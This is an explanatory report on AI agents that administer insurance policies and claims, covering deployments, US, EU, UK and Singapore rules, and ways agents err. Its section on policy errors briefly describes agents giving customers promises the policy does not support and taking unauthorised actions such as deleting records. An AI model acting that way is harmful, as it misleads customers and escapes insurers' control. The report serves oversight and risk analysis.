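# AI agents managing insurance policies and products: how they fail and how they are overseen

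## What AI agents do inside an insurer

An insurance policy is a written contract in which a company promises to pay money if a particular kind of loss happens, in exchange for a regular payment called the premium. Much of an insurer's daily work is keeping records of who has cover, for what, at what price, and how much the company owes after a loss. Software that follows fixed rules has done a good part of that work for decades. In 2025 and 2026, some insurers began trying AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and use software tools without a human instruction at each step. With the right access, an agent can change the address on a policy, gather evidence about a suspicious claim, pay a customer, or prepare a change to the prices that thousands of customers will pay. Insurance law binds the insurer whether a person or an agent does the work.

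### One policy, from quote to cancellation

Following a single policy is the easiest way to see how much an agent can do. For example, a driver who wants to insure her car for a year asks for a quote, which is an offer of cover at a stated price. The insurer collects her age, address, driving record and the details of the car, and an underwriter (or a program) decides whether to accept her and on what terms. An agent could fill in the application from her emails, order the report on her driving record, choose her price class and send the offer. Although she hasn't paid anything yet, a wrong postcode at this stage would make her price wrong for the whole year.

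She accepts the $1,200 price. The insurer issues the policy, which creates a policy record, a billing account and a proof of insurance. This begins policy administration, the work of issuing, changing, renewing, billing and ending policies. An agent with access to these systems could enter the start date and coverage limits in the record, set up the payment plan and charge her bank account.

After four months she adds her son as a driver. Insurers call a change to an existing policy an endorsement. Suppose adding him raises the yearly price to $1,500. With eight months left, the agent would add his name, bill her another $200 and send new documents. A mistake here can stay in the record for a long time, because nobody has much reason to look at the list of drivers until one of them crashes.

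In month six the son has an accident. The mother reports it and makes a claim, a request for payment under the policy. A claims handler, or adjuster, checks whether the policy covers the accident, estimates the damage and sets a reserve, the amount the insurer sets aside for what it expects to pay. The repair costs $3,000, the policy leaves the first $500 to the customer, and the insurer pays $2,500. An AI agent could open the file, change the reserve, ask for photographs, pay the garage, or close the file without paying anyone. If another driver caused the crash, it could start recovering the money from that driver's insurer. If the claim looks odd, it could search earlier claims for a pattern and add a fraud marker that delays payment.

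At the end of the year, the policy can be renewed for a new term, usually at a new price. An agent could calculate that price, send the notice and take the payment, or record that the insurer will not renew. If the driver instead sells the car after nine months and cancels, an insurer that refunds by the month owes her a quarter of her $1,500 premium, or $375. Each stage uses the records from earlier stages without checking them, so if the endorsement had never been recorded, the refund would have been $300, and the insurer might also have refused her son's claim.

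Each policy belongs to a product, which consists of the standard wording, the rules on who may buy it, and the table of rates. In the United States, an insurer justifies its prices to a state regulator in a rate filing. In the European Union, insurers must design, test and monitor each product for the customers it is meant for, a duty called product oversight and governance. An agent could analyse past losses, draft new wording or edit the rate table. Unlike an endorsement, an edit to the rate table reaches every affected customer at the next quote or renewal.

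### Predictive AI, generative AI and AI agents

Insurers used AI long before agents, and the older kinds are still at work in many of the steps above. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates the financial strength of insurers, set out the differences for a working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which US state insurance regulators coordinate. In the draft minutes that NAIC (2026) published, he separates three types:

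- Predictive AI scores, ranks, classifies or flags something. On the driver's claim, it might put a number on the likelihood of fraud.
- Generative AI creates new content, such as a summary of the accident report or a draft letter. Its output can sound confident when it is wrong.
- Agentic AI works through a series of steps toward a goal. It can look things up, update a system, or move a piece of work to its next stage.

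The same regulators are drafting an AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of optional questionnaires that examiners can use to find out how an insurer uses AI. Version 5.0 of the draft added a definition of agentic AI, which covers systems that can work toward an objective over several steps without needing a person's input at every step, for instance by choosing an action, taking it through a tool and adjusting to the result. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes a later version, which the working group planned to put up for adoption in mid-November 2026.

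Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Software around the model gives it a goal, the text of the case and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call, such as "look up policy" or "issue refund". The model picks a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next one. This repeats until the task is complete or the agent passes the case to a person, which insurers call escalation. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sorts tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Looking up the driver's policy is perception, working out the $375 is reasoning, and sending it to her is action. An agent's permissions determine which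 data it can read and which actions it can take, and software outside the model enforces them.

One type of system can contain another. An agent that handles claims may use a fraud score from a predictive model and write its letters with a generative one, so it has the weaknesses of both. Imsirovic was particularly worried that one error by an agent could cause others throughout a workflow before a person could intervene. He also warned the regulators against ranking the three types by danger, because the risk depends on several other factors, including the importance of the decision. For example, a pricing model that takes no actions itself can still overcharge many people.

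### Automate, augment, support

The regulators also have three terms for how much of a decision the system leaves to a person. For the driver's claim, the system automates the decision if it approves the $2,500 and pays the garage with no human intervention. It augments the decision if it recommends paying $2,500 and an adjuster then decides. It supports the adjuster if it only summarises the accident report and the repair estimate, without suggesting what to do.

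Under version 5.0 of the supplement, a model that automates or augments a decision about consumers has "direct consumer impact", and the insurer has to report such models in separate columns. A model that only supports a decision falls outside that category. The boundary will be less clear in practice, because a summary that omits the one document in the customer's favour can determine the outcome of a claim as much as a recommendation can.

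A single agent can also work at several levels of autonomy at once. It might check cover without human review, recommend an amount, and leave the payment to a person. The term "human in the loop" describes how such a system handles the payment, but it is misleading about the check on cover.

### How far insurers have gone

Imsirovic told the regulators that agents are mostly in early pilots and less widespread than generative AI, partly because insurers worry about operations and regulation. The deployments he sees are mainly in lower-stakes roles, such as research assistance and a chatbot for frequently asked questions. A chatbot that only answers questions would barely meet the regulators' definition of agentic AI, so agents that can change a policy may be rarer than his description suggests. His view is only an informed impression, because AM Best has no official process for gathering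 data on how insurers govern AI, and most of what companies tell him about it comes in conversation, with little documentation.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*, from February 2026, describes systems that read emails and scanned forms, apply policy rules, send exceptions to human adjusters and can in many cases trigger payments or notices to customers. Its named examples are more limited than the headline suggests. Sedgwick, a large claims management company, has an application that brings up policy information for its claims staff and automates routine interactions. In underwriting, insurers are testing agents that flag missing information before a human underwriter makes the final decision.

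Allianz, the German insurance group, has the clearest public example of an agent in claims. Its Project Nemo handles claims for spoiled food, typically after a storm cuts the power. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven specialised agents process each claim, from checking cover to detecting fraud, and a human makes the final decision on the payout. Allianz Australia (2026) dates the launch to July 2025 and describes the Australian system as a pilot. The sums are small, and Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that a claim under 500 Australian dollars takes less than one day to process, down from about seven. Maria Janssen, Allianz's chief transformation officer, told Insurance News that this was the first agentic project of its kind in the group. Allianz (2026) counts more than 900 AI use cases of all kinds in its internal register.

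Allianz automates far more in its German pet insurance, where it does not speak of agents. It reports that 49.7% of those claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, with simple cases paid within a few hours. The system makes the final decision on these claims, although customers can always reach a person. "Fully automated" and "agentic" are therefore different properties. A program with fixed rules can pay a vet's bill without human review, while seven agents may do all the preparation on a food spoilage claim and still need a person to approve it. All of these are company claims, and they measure volume and speed, not how many payments were correct.

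Swiss Re, a reinsurer that also insures large companies directly, often appears in the same lists of deployments. Its generative AI tool ClaimsGenAI, in use since mid-2024, gives claims handlers guidance and raises alerts, while people investigate and decide. Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims* reports that the tool produced over 1,000 alerts about possible irregularities in its first year, which led to expert reviews, and that it found hundreds of chances to recover money from third parties that human handlers had missed. Nothing in that account requires the tool to change a record or move money, so it is weak evidence for the spread of agents. The alert count also doesn't show how many alerts were right.

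The boldest claim comes from Richard Hartley, who runs the software company Cytora. *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports his view that Cytora's deployment at Zurich, the Swiss insurer, shows agentic AI to be past the experimental stage. Hartley has a commercial interest in that view, and his claim does not establish what the agent may do on its own at Zurich or who makes the final decision there. Without those two facts, the case is weak evidence against AM Best's more cautious view.

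Taken at face value, the named cases fit Imsirovic's description fairly well. Regulators may provide better figures, since twelve US states have been piloting the supplement with insurers. But version 5.0 of the supplement puts generative and agentic models in the same column, and its list of insurance operations has no row for policy administration, so an insurer could fill it in truthfully without revealing whether any agent can cancel a policy.

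### What the study of 177,000 agent tools can show

The largest dataset on agents comes from a study by Stein that is not about insurance. The study is part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, and Imsirovic cited it to the regulators as a sign of where the technology is going. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools that developers built between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, and human experts who checked samples agreed with it 81% of the time. Action tools, which change external systems, rose from 27% to 65% of usage over that period.

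Stein measured usage by downloads and could not observe whether an agent called any of the tools in a package after someone installed it. Download figures existed for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and the calculation counts each download as one use of every tool in the package. Stein cautions that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run in routine production.

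The study is even more limited as evidence about insurers, and cannot show how many of them run agents or what those agents are allowed to change. About 90% of the downloads were of tools for software development and other IT work. The category nearest to insurance, which covers business management, finance and customer service, made up 18% of the tools and about 5% of the downloads, with no separate figure for insurers. The study also covers only public tools. A connection between an agent and an insurer's own policy or claims system would normally be private, so the most relevant tools are the least likely to be in the data.

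Two of its findings still matter to insurers. The first is that the number of public packages with a tool for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026 (Imsirovic quoted slightly lower figures), though part of that growth was in cryptocurrency. Tools that let an agent move money are therefore easy to get, whether or not insurers use them. The second is that much of the growth in action tools came from general-purpose ones that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Stein points out that narrow tools are easier to govern, because a tool that does one thing has a clear risk profile. Many insurers run old systems that weren't designed for agents, and having an agent use the same screens as a clerk is a tempting alternative to an expensive rebuild. But the agent could then do anything the clerk's login allows, which might include issuing refunds,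 while a narrow tool could limit it to changing addresses.

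## Which rules apply and who is responsible

Suppose an AI agent with a clerk's login cancels the wrong driver's policy, and she crashes before anyone notices. Her contract is with the insurer, so the insurer has to answer her claim. The agent owes her nothing, because software cannot be a party to a contract. The insurer also holds a licence, which software cannot hold, and its regulator can fine it or stop it from selling policies.

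Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* quotes a March 2026 issue brief from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The NAIC calls AI a tool and maintains that existing insurance law applies whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision. It was arguing against proposals in Congress to restrict state rules on AI, so it had a reason to stress that state law already covers the subject. But the legal point doesn't depend on that dispute. If a law requires an insurer to investigate a claim reasonably before refusing it, an insurer that refuses without doing so breaks the law, whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor handled the claim.

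### When a vendor supplies the agent

Many insurers will rent an agent from a software company instead of building one. If the vendor replaces the language model inside a claims agent, the agent might start reading a flood exclusion too broadly and closing valid claims. The insurer would still owe those customers their money. It may be able to recover its losses from the vendor, depending on their contract.

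Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators in August 2026 that a vendor's change can alter how a system behaves even if the insurer has changed nothing, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). An insurer therefore needs to understand how the system behaves, be able to test it and step in, and know how hard it would be to replace. Some of this depends on contract terms, such as the right to test and notice of important updates, and he warned that these can be much harder to obtain than controls the insurer sets up itself. He also saw a danger to the whole market, because one weakness at a shared vendor could affect many insurers at once, while each sees only its own dependency.

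An insurer can be fully responsible for a system it has little power to inspect. If it can't get notice of updates, it can still limit what the agent is allowed to do, because the insurer's own software enforces those limits.

US insurance regulators mostly oversee vendors through the insurer. Legal 500 reports that under version 7.0 of the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, an examiner may ask how the insurer gets enough evidence to monitor a vendor's model and how it learns of changes or incidents. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* predicts that these questions will indirectly affect managing general agents and third-party administrators, outside companies that sell policies or handle claims on an insurer's behalf. The NAIC is working on a separate framework for third-party data and models. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* lists it among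 the initiatives that could raise expectations of how insurers oversee vendors.

Two binding European Union laws hold insurers fully responsible for work they outsource. Solvency II, the main law on how insurers are run and how much capital they hold, covers any outsourced work. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers IT services and lists terms that the insurer's contract with the provider must contain.

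### Where, which insurance, which decision

The other rules depend on where the insurer sells the policy, what kind of insurance it is, and what the agent decides. For example, if an agent recommends refusing a claim for a damaged car in Wisconsin, the general law on claims applies, and an examiner may ask how the insurer supervises the agent. If the claim is for surgery in California, only a licensed clinician may refuse it on medical grounds. If the customer lives in Germany, EU data protection law limits what the insurer may do without human involvement, whether the claim is for a car or an operation.

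These rules also differ in legal force. An insurer that breaks a statute can face penalties. A supervisory expectation is a regulator's published view of how an insurer should comply, and an insurer that ignores it can expect the regulator to question it closely. Ignoring voluntary guidance leads to neither.

### The Model Bulletin in the United States

States are the main regulators of insurance in the United States. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) can't make law for them, but it drafts model laws and bulletins that they can adopt. In December 2023 it adopted the Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers, a notice that each state regulator can issue to the insurers it supervises.

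The Bulletin starts from existing law, including the state acts on unfair trade practices, unfair claims settlement and insurance rates. Under it, a regulator expects an insurer that uses AI to have a written programme covering governance, documentation, testing and oversight of third parties. The programme should be stricter where an error could do more harm to consumers. The Bulletin was written before agents were common, and it applies to them only because its definition of an AI system is broad.

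A regulator would normally bring a case under one of the underlying acts, not under the Bulletin itself. If an agent refused the claim for the son's accident without a reasonable investigation, the insurer would be violating the claims settlement law. The missing programme would still make it harder for the insurer to show that the refusal was an isolated mistake.

About 24 states had adopted the Bulletin by March 2026, according to Mondaq, and a Mondaq article from the autumn still put the figure at about half. Insurers in the other states have the same duties under the underlying acts, but less warning of what their regulators will ask to see.

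### The Supplement's four exhibits

The Supplement is meant to help examiners find out what an insurer actually does, since a written programme shows only what it intends to do. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* notes that the regulators dropped the Supplement's earlier name, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to reduce confusion about its purpose. Examiners use it under powers they already have, and it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

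Its four questionnaires are called exhibits, and a regulator can use or shorten any of them:

- Exhibit A asks how many AI systems the insurer uses in each part of its business, and how many of its models affect consumers directly or have a material financial impact.
- Exhibit B asks how the insurer governs AI, as a checklist or in narrative form. In version 5.0 the narrative form includes a question on how the insurer assesses the autonomy and reversibility of its systems, which is one of the most relevant questions for agents.
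- Exhibit C asks for details of each high-risk model, such as its limitations, its last test date and whether it automates, augments or supports a decision.
- Exhibit D asks what data the models use and where the data come from.

An examiner would normally start with Exhibit A and might stop there. For example, if the answers show that the insurer's AI has little to do with claims, an examiner looking into claims practices could continue with the ordinary examination handbook. The insurer uses its own criteria to decide which of its models are high-risk, so a company that rates its policy agent as low-risk might never describe it in Exhibit C unless the examiner questions the rating.

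The twelve pilot states are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The states began work in March 2026 according to the NAIC's minutes, but in January according to the Mondaq article from March. Some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were due to take part.

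### What the industry objected to

Hilton also reported heavy criticism from trade groups before the pilot began. The fullest statement of their case is a July 2026 letter from the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93% of the US life insurance industry's assets. The ACLI mainly complained that the definition of an AI system was so broad that it could cover ordinary formulas.

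The argument was largely about the generalised linear model, or GLM, a statistical formula that insurers have long used to set prices. In car insurance, a GLM might multiply a base price by one factor for the driver's age and another for postcode. Anyone with the table of factors can work out how a price was calculated, and regulators often see that table in a rate filing. The ACLI argued that including such models would add a lot of reporting and that regulators would learn little from it. It cited the EU's insurance authority, which had concluded that the risks of these models come mainly from governance and business practices rather than the type of model.

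That finding supports the regulators too. If governance is the main source of risk, they have a case for asking about the governance of even a simple model, and version 5.0 warned that GLMs can also produce unfair discrimination. As a compromise, version 7.0 allows but doesn't require a regulator to leave out GLMs and other fixed, transparent models altogether. Even if the regulator excludes a GLM, the insurer should expect questions about an agent that prepares changes to its factors.

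The ACLI also wanted separate questions for market conduct examinations, which look at how an insurer treats customers, and financial examinations, which look at whether it can pay its debts. Regulators had discussed this in December 2025. According to the NAIC's published minutes, one regulator said that financial risk and consumer harm cannot be separated, and another said that the drafting group lacked the resources for two tools but might split the tool later.

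The industry had more success with its other requests. Version 5.0 dropped the rows for legal and compliance work and for services to insurance agents and brokers, both of which the ACLI had questioned. The ACLI wanted to delete Exhibit D or, failing that, limit it to high-risk systems, and version 7.0 limits it to data used in high-risk models. Version 7.0 also dropped a question on testing for "proxy relationships", where a harmless-looking factor such as a postcode stands in for a protected trait such as race. Its removal is a loss for anyone worried about discrimination, because a model can discriminate through a proxy without using the trait itself.

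The regulators kept the questions on how insurers discover AI tools that staff use without approval and how they govern general AI assistants, although companies had objected that these could cover routine office software. They also refused to limit "Adverse Consumer Impact" to outcomes that break insurance rules, a limit that applied to a similar term in Version 5.0. Without it, a lawful price increase or refusal to renew could count as an adverse impact, as the industry fears. But the broader wording is useful for overseeing agents. If an agent refuses to renew 5,000 policies in a night, an examiner would want to know before anyone has decided whether each refusal was lawful.

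Version 7.0 also removed Exhibit C's separate question on agentic AI and added guidance on whether human reviewers have real authority to change a decision. By contrast, the examination framework that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published in September 2026 includes specific guidance on AI agents (Legal 500, *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions*, 2026).

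### Whether the Supplement was adopted

The working group may have adopted version 7.0 at the NAIC's meeting of 14–17 November 2026, but this is unconfirmed. Legal 500's article is dated 18 November but still describes the vote as planned. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) confirms that the meeting took place in Dallas, but it is about insurers' investments and capital. Until the NAIC publishes a record of the vote, it is safer to call version 7.0 a draft.

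The vote matters to insurers mostly because adoption would make it more likely that an insurer operating in 30 states gets similar questions in each. Adoption would not make the Supplement law, and the pilot states have already shown that they can ask these questions without adoption.

Individual states may also go further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) describes a proposal that would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions. This requirement addresses the specific risks of agents much more directly than anything in the Bulletin, but it is only a proposal. California is at an earlier stage, with its insurance department asking insurers how they use AI (*California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

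### State laws that require a human decision

Several states have passed laws on who may refuse care under health insurance, so Mondaq's description of Colorado as the only state to have imposed new requirements through legislation is too narrow if it is meant to cover health insurance. Health insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary, sometimes before the patient receives it (prior authorisation). A wrong refusal at that stage can delay an operation, and a later payment does not undo the delay. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) observes that health insurers, doctors and hospitals are adopting AI much faster than they adopted electronic records, without substantial federal intervention.

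California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity. A 2025 Texas law bars those who review medical necessity from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", but allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection. In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

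All three laws rule out an agent that automates denials. Arizona's law does not rule out one that recommends a denial, as long as the medical director makes an independent judgment. That design is riskier in Texas, because a recommendation that shapes the outcome could count as making the decision "partly". An agent that only gathers the medical records is the safest design under all three laws, though a misleading summary could still influence the doctor.

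None of these three laws stops an agent from approving care. State insurance law generally does not cover health plans that large employers fund themselves, and the three laws do not apply to refused car or home insurance claims.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. The only entry specific to insurance covers AI systems intended for risk assessment and pricing of individual people in life and health insurance. An agent that prices the driver's life insurance would be on the list, but one that prices her car insurance, changes her address or pays her garage would not. The Act makes an exception for systems that do only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people, as most risk assessment does.

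The Act's high-risk list for insurance does not include fraud detection. Its entry on credit scoring explicitly excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, and its preamble states that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk. This exclusion is hard to justify on the basis of harm to customers, because a false fraud flag can delay a payment for months and make it hard to buy insurance elsewhere, which may be worse than paying a slightly wrong price for life cover.

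For high-risk uses, the Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider has to manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to that oversight and keep logs. An insurer that deploys AI for life or health pricing must also assess how the system affects people's fundamental rights before first using it. If an insurer takes a general-purpose agent that was not high-risk and starts using it to price life insurance, the insurer becomes the provider under the Act and takes on the heavier duties, even if it did not intend to.

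The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. The new date for the uses on this list is 2 December 2027.

How the Act will fit with insurance law is still unclear. In April 2026 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the national insurance supervisors, published a letter with proposals. According to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026), EIOPA warned that the Act could overlap or conflict with Solvency II, DORA and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which contains the EU's product oversight duties. It also warned that supervision could be inconsistent if countries assign it to an authority other than their insurance supervisor.

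### EIOPA's Opinion on everything else

Most work by AI agents in insurance falls outside the AI Act's high-risk list. EIOPA's Opinion of August 2025 covers AI in insurance that the Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk. The Opinion creates no new duties. It explains to national supervisors how they should apply the laws that already bind insurers, so it works much like the NAIC's Bulletin.

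Under the Opinion, an insurer first assesses how much harm each use of AI could do. The factors include the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data, how autonomously the system works and how much customers need the cover, for instance because the law requires them to have it. The insurer then chooses controls in proportion to the potential harm, in areas such as fairness, data quality, record keeping, explanations to customers, human oversight and security. It remains responsible for systems it buys as well as those it builds.

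Car insurance may deserve more care than its absence from the high-risk list suggests, because people cannot legally drive without it. An agent with access to a million car policies would score high on autonomy and on the number of people affected. The weakness of a proportionate approach is that the insurer makes the first assessment itself and has a commercial reason to find the risk low.

### Decisions with no human involved

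The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to every line of insurance. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Cancelling a policy or refusing a large claim would almost certainly have such effects. Exceptions apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer must be able to give her side, contest the result and have a human intervene. The conditions are stricter for health data.

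An insurer cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The case was about credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor's fraud score that claims handlers almost always follow.

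German law adds an exception that lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if it gives the customer what she asked for. Allianz's automatic payments for pet insurance claims qualify when they cover the full amount claimed. Like the US health laws, German law is stricter about automatic refusals than automatic approvals. This makes sense as protection for the individual customer, who has little reason to object to being paid in full. But it does not protect against an agent that pays too many claims, which eventually raises other customers' premiums.

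### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK has no separate rulebook for AI in insurance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, relies on existing rules. The most important is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their areas of the business, so a regulator investigating a faulty agent could question the executive responsible. In January 2026 the FCA began a review of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services, including the effects of AI agents. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had already loosened the UK version of Article 22. It allows more automated decisions if safeguards are in place, but keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

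Singapore has been more explicit about agents. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises insurers as well as banks, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that cover AI agents. Breaking such guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect how the authority judges a firm. In January 2026 another government body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in any industry. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers from the start and to keep people accountable for what the agent does.

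The table sorts the main rules by legal force.

| Legal force | Rule | Where | What it means for an agent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | State acts on claims, rates and unfair practices | US | The insurer has the same duties as for work by staff | In force |
| Binding law | Laws on denials of health care | California, Texas, Arizona | A clinician must decide; limits on AI advice vary | In force |
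| Binding law | AI Act, high-risk duties | EU | Apply to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | From 2 December 2027 |
| Binding law | GDPR, Article 22 | EU | Limits serious decisions made with no human involved | In force |
| Binding law | Solvency II and DORA | EU | The insurer stays responsible for outsourced work and IT services | In force |
| Binding law | Consumer Duty and senior managers regime | UK | Firms must seek good outcomes, and named executives are accountable | In force |
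| Supervisory expectation | NAIC Model Bulletin | About half of US states | The insurer should have a written AI programme | Adopted by the NAIC in 2023 |
| Supervisory expectation | AI Risk Evaluation Supplement | US states that choose to use it | Examiners may ask about the agent and its controls | Version 7.0, vote unconfirmed |
| Supervisory expectation | EIOPA Opinion | EU | Controls should match the possible harm | Published August 2025 |
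| Supervisory expectation | Guidelines on AI risk management | Singapore | Would cover agents expressly | Proposed November 2025 |
| Voluntary guidance | Framework for agentic AI | Singapore | Advises limits on agents and human accountability | Published January 2026 |
| Proposal | Connecticut's plan for AI testing | Connecticut | Would require a way to halt unauthorised actions | Reported December 2026 |

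## Errors in policy administration

An insurer is responsible for its AI agent's mistakes, but mistakes in policy administration can take months or years to find, because many customers never read their policy documents and only learn what the record contains when they make a claim. Clerks make most of the same mistakes, but an AI agent can make them faster and is more likely to repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

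### Six ways an agent can get a policy wrong

Suppose the driver from the earlier example writes, "My son is off to university, so please take him off the car until June." The agent's tool for changing drivers accepts a name and a start date but no end date, and the agent removes the son permanently. Her bill goes down and she gets a confirmation, so the change appears to have worked. She could catch the mistake by reading the new documents closely. Otherwise, she finds out only if he crashes after he starts driving the car again. A misread request that reduces cover tends to stay hidden longer than one that adds cover, because people notice a higher bill.

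An agent can end a policy that should have continued. It might treat a customer's remark, "I'm thinking of leaving," as an instruction to cancel. It might also match a driver's payment to someone else's account, so that her policy lapses (ends because the insurer has no record of the premium). She is then driving without insurance, which is usually illegal. If she reads the notice, she will know within days. But if the notice went to an old address and she had paid for the whole year in advance, she may find out only at renewal or after an accident. With life insurance, the family might discover the lapse years later, after the policyholder has died and can no longer explain what happened. The insurer could also owe claims on a policy that its own records show as ended, because US states generally require advance notice of a cancellation, and one without proper notice may have no legal effect.

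An agent can make the requested change to the wrong policy. A search for "Maria Lopez" may return two customers, and an agent that takes the first result could cancel the wrong customer's policy while the one who asked to cancel keeps paying. According to NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best told the regulators that some systems carry information from one task to the next, which could cause the same error if the agent reuses the previous customer's policy number. The customer who is still paying will probably notice on her next bank statement. An unexpected letter may be the only sign for the customer whose policy was cancelled, and if it contains the other customer's details, the insurer also has a privacy breach.

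Repeated transactions often start with a timeout. For example, an agent calls a tool to refund $375, and the payment system sends the money, but the network loses the reply. The agent receives only an error message, so it tries again and the customer gets $750. The payment system can prevent this if each refund has a unique reference, retries use the same reference, and the system ignores any reference it has already processed. Duplicate refunds can take longer to discover than duplicate charges, which customers will probably report within a month. A customer may not report an extra refund, so the error may remain until the insurer's accountants compare the bank statement with the policy records.

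Duplicate policies can last much longer when each looks like an ordinary sale. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates how insurers in Australia treat their customers. ASIC's *When the price is not right* (2023) describes how the insurance business of Westpac, a large bank, sold more than 7,000 customers two or more policies for the same property at the same time. Westpac's customers got A$11 million back, and a court ordered the bank to pay a A$15 million penalty because it lacked adequate controls to detect and prevent duplicates. ASIC does not attribute these sales to timeouts or AI, but an AI agent could produce the same result by retrying the tool that issues policies.

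A promise that the policy doesn't support is harder to find, because it leaves the policy record unchanged. The driver might ask a chat agent whether her son is covered while he delivers pizzas. Many personal car policies exclude deliveries, but the agent says yes, and she decides not to buy separate cover. The only record of the mistake is the conversation, which nobody has a reason to read until the insurer refuses a claim and she produces a screenshot. Whether the insurer has to pay depends on local law and on how far she relied on the answer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites invented refund policies from 2022 as an early example of harm from AI.

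Finally, an agent can delete records, perhaps because someone asked it to clear out duplicates or free some storage. A small deletion can be harder to reverse than a large one. Staff will notice within minutes if the agent deletes a whole database, but they may take a year to notice that 50 old claims are gone, and by then the insurer may have overwritten every backup that contained them.

### How one wrong entry spreads

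Insurers connect their systems so that a change in one updates the others. Suppose the agent removes the son at the end of month five, just before his accident. That night the billing system credits the mother $175 for the seven remaining months at $25 each. Another system sends her new documents without his name. When she reports the accident in month six, the claims system doesn't find the son on the policy and marks the accident as not covered. The insurer refuses the $2,500 claim and reduces the reserve to zero. If nobody corrects the record, the insurer will also leave him out when it calculates the renewal price.

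The agent made the only mistake. The billing, claims and reserving systems applied their rules correctly to its wrong entry, so checking any of them separately would reveal no error. Putting the son back on the policy would not withdraw the refusal letter or restore the reserve, which must be corrected separately.

One missing reserve of $2,500 makes no difference to an insurer's accounts. The error would be much more serious if the son had injured someone, and more serious still if the agent had removed drivers from thousands of policies, because the insurer would then underestimate what it owes. Since insurers use past claims to set future prices, wrongly refused claims could also make next year's prices too low. Imsirovic described a similar escalation for an AI claims tool, in which an operational problem becomes a regulatory one if customers are treated inconsistently, and a financial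 one if it affects payments or reserves.

He also suggested that an agent with a narrowly defined role in processing endorsements may need less governance than one that pays claims. That is reasonable for changing a phone number, but an agent that removes a driver is deciding in advance that the insurer will refuse certain claims, at a time when nobody is thinking about a claim. An insurer that sorts its agents by department could therefore underestimate how much governance the ones in policy administration need. It would do better to look at which fields an agent can change and which later decisions depend on them.

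### Forty thousand renewals a night

The number of customers harmed depends on whether an agent's errors have separate causes or a common one. Suppose an insurer's agent renews 40,000 policies every night and makes a random error, such as misreading a date, on 0.5% of them. If the errors are independent, meaning that each is unrelated to the others, they produce 200 wrong policies a night and 600 after three nights.

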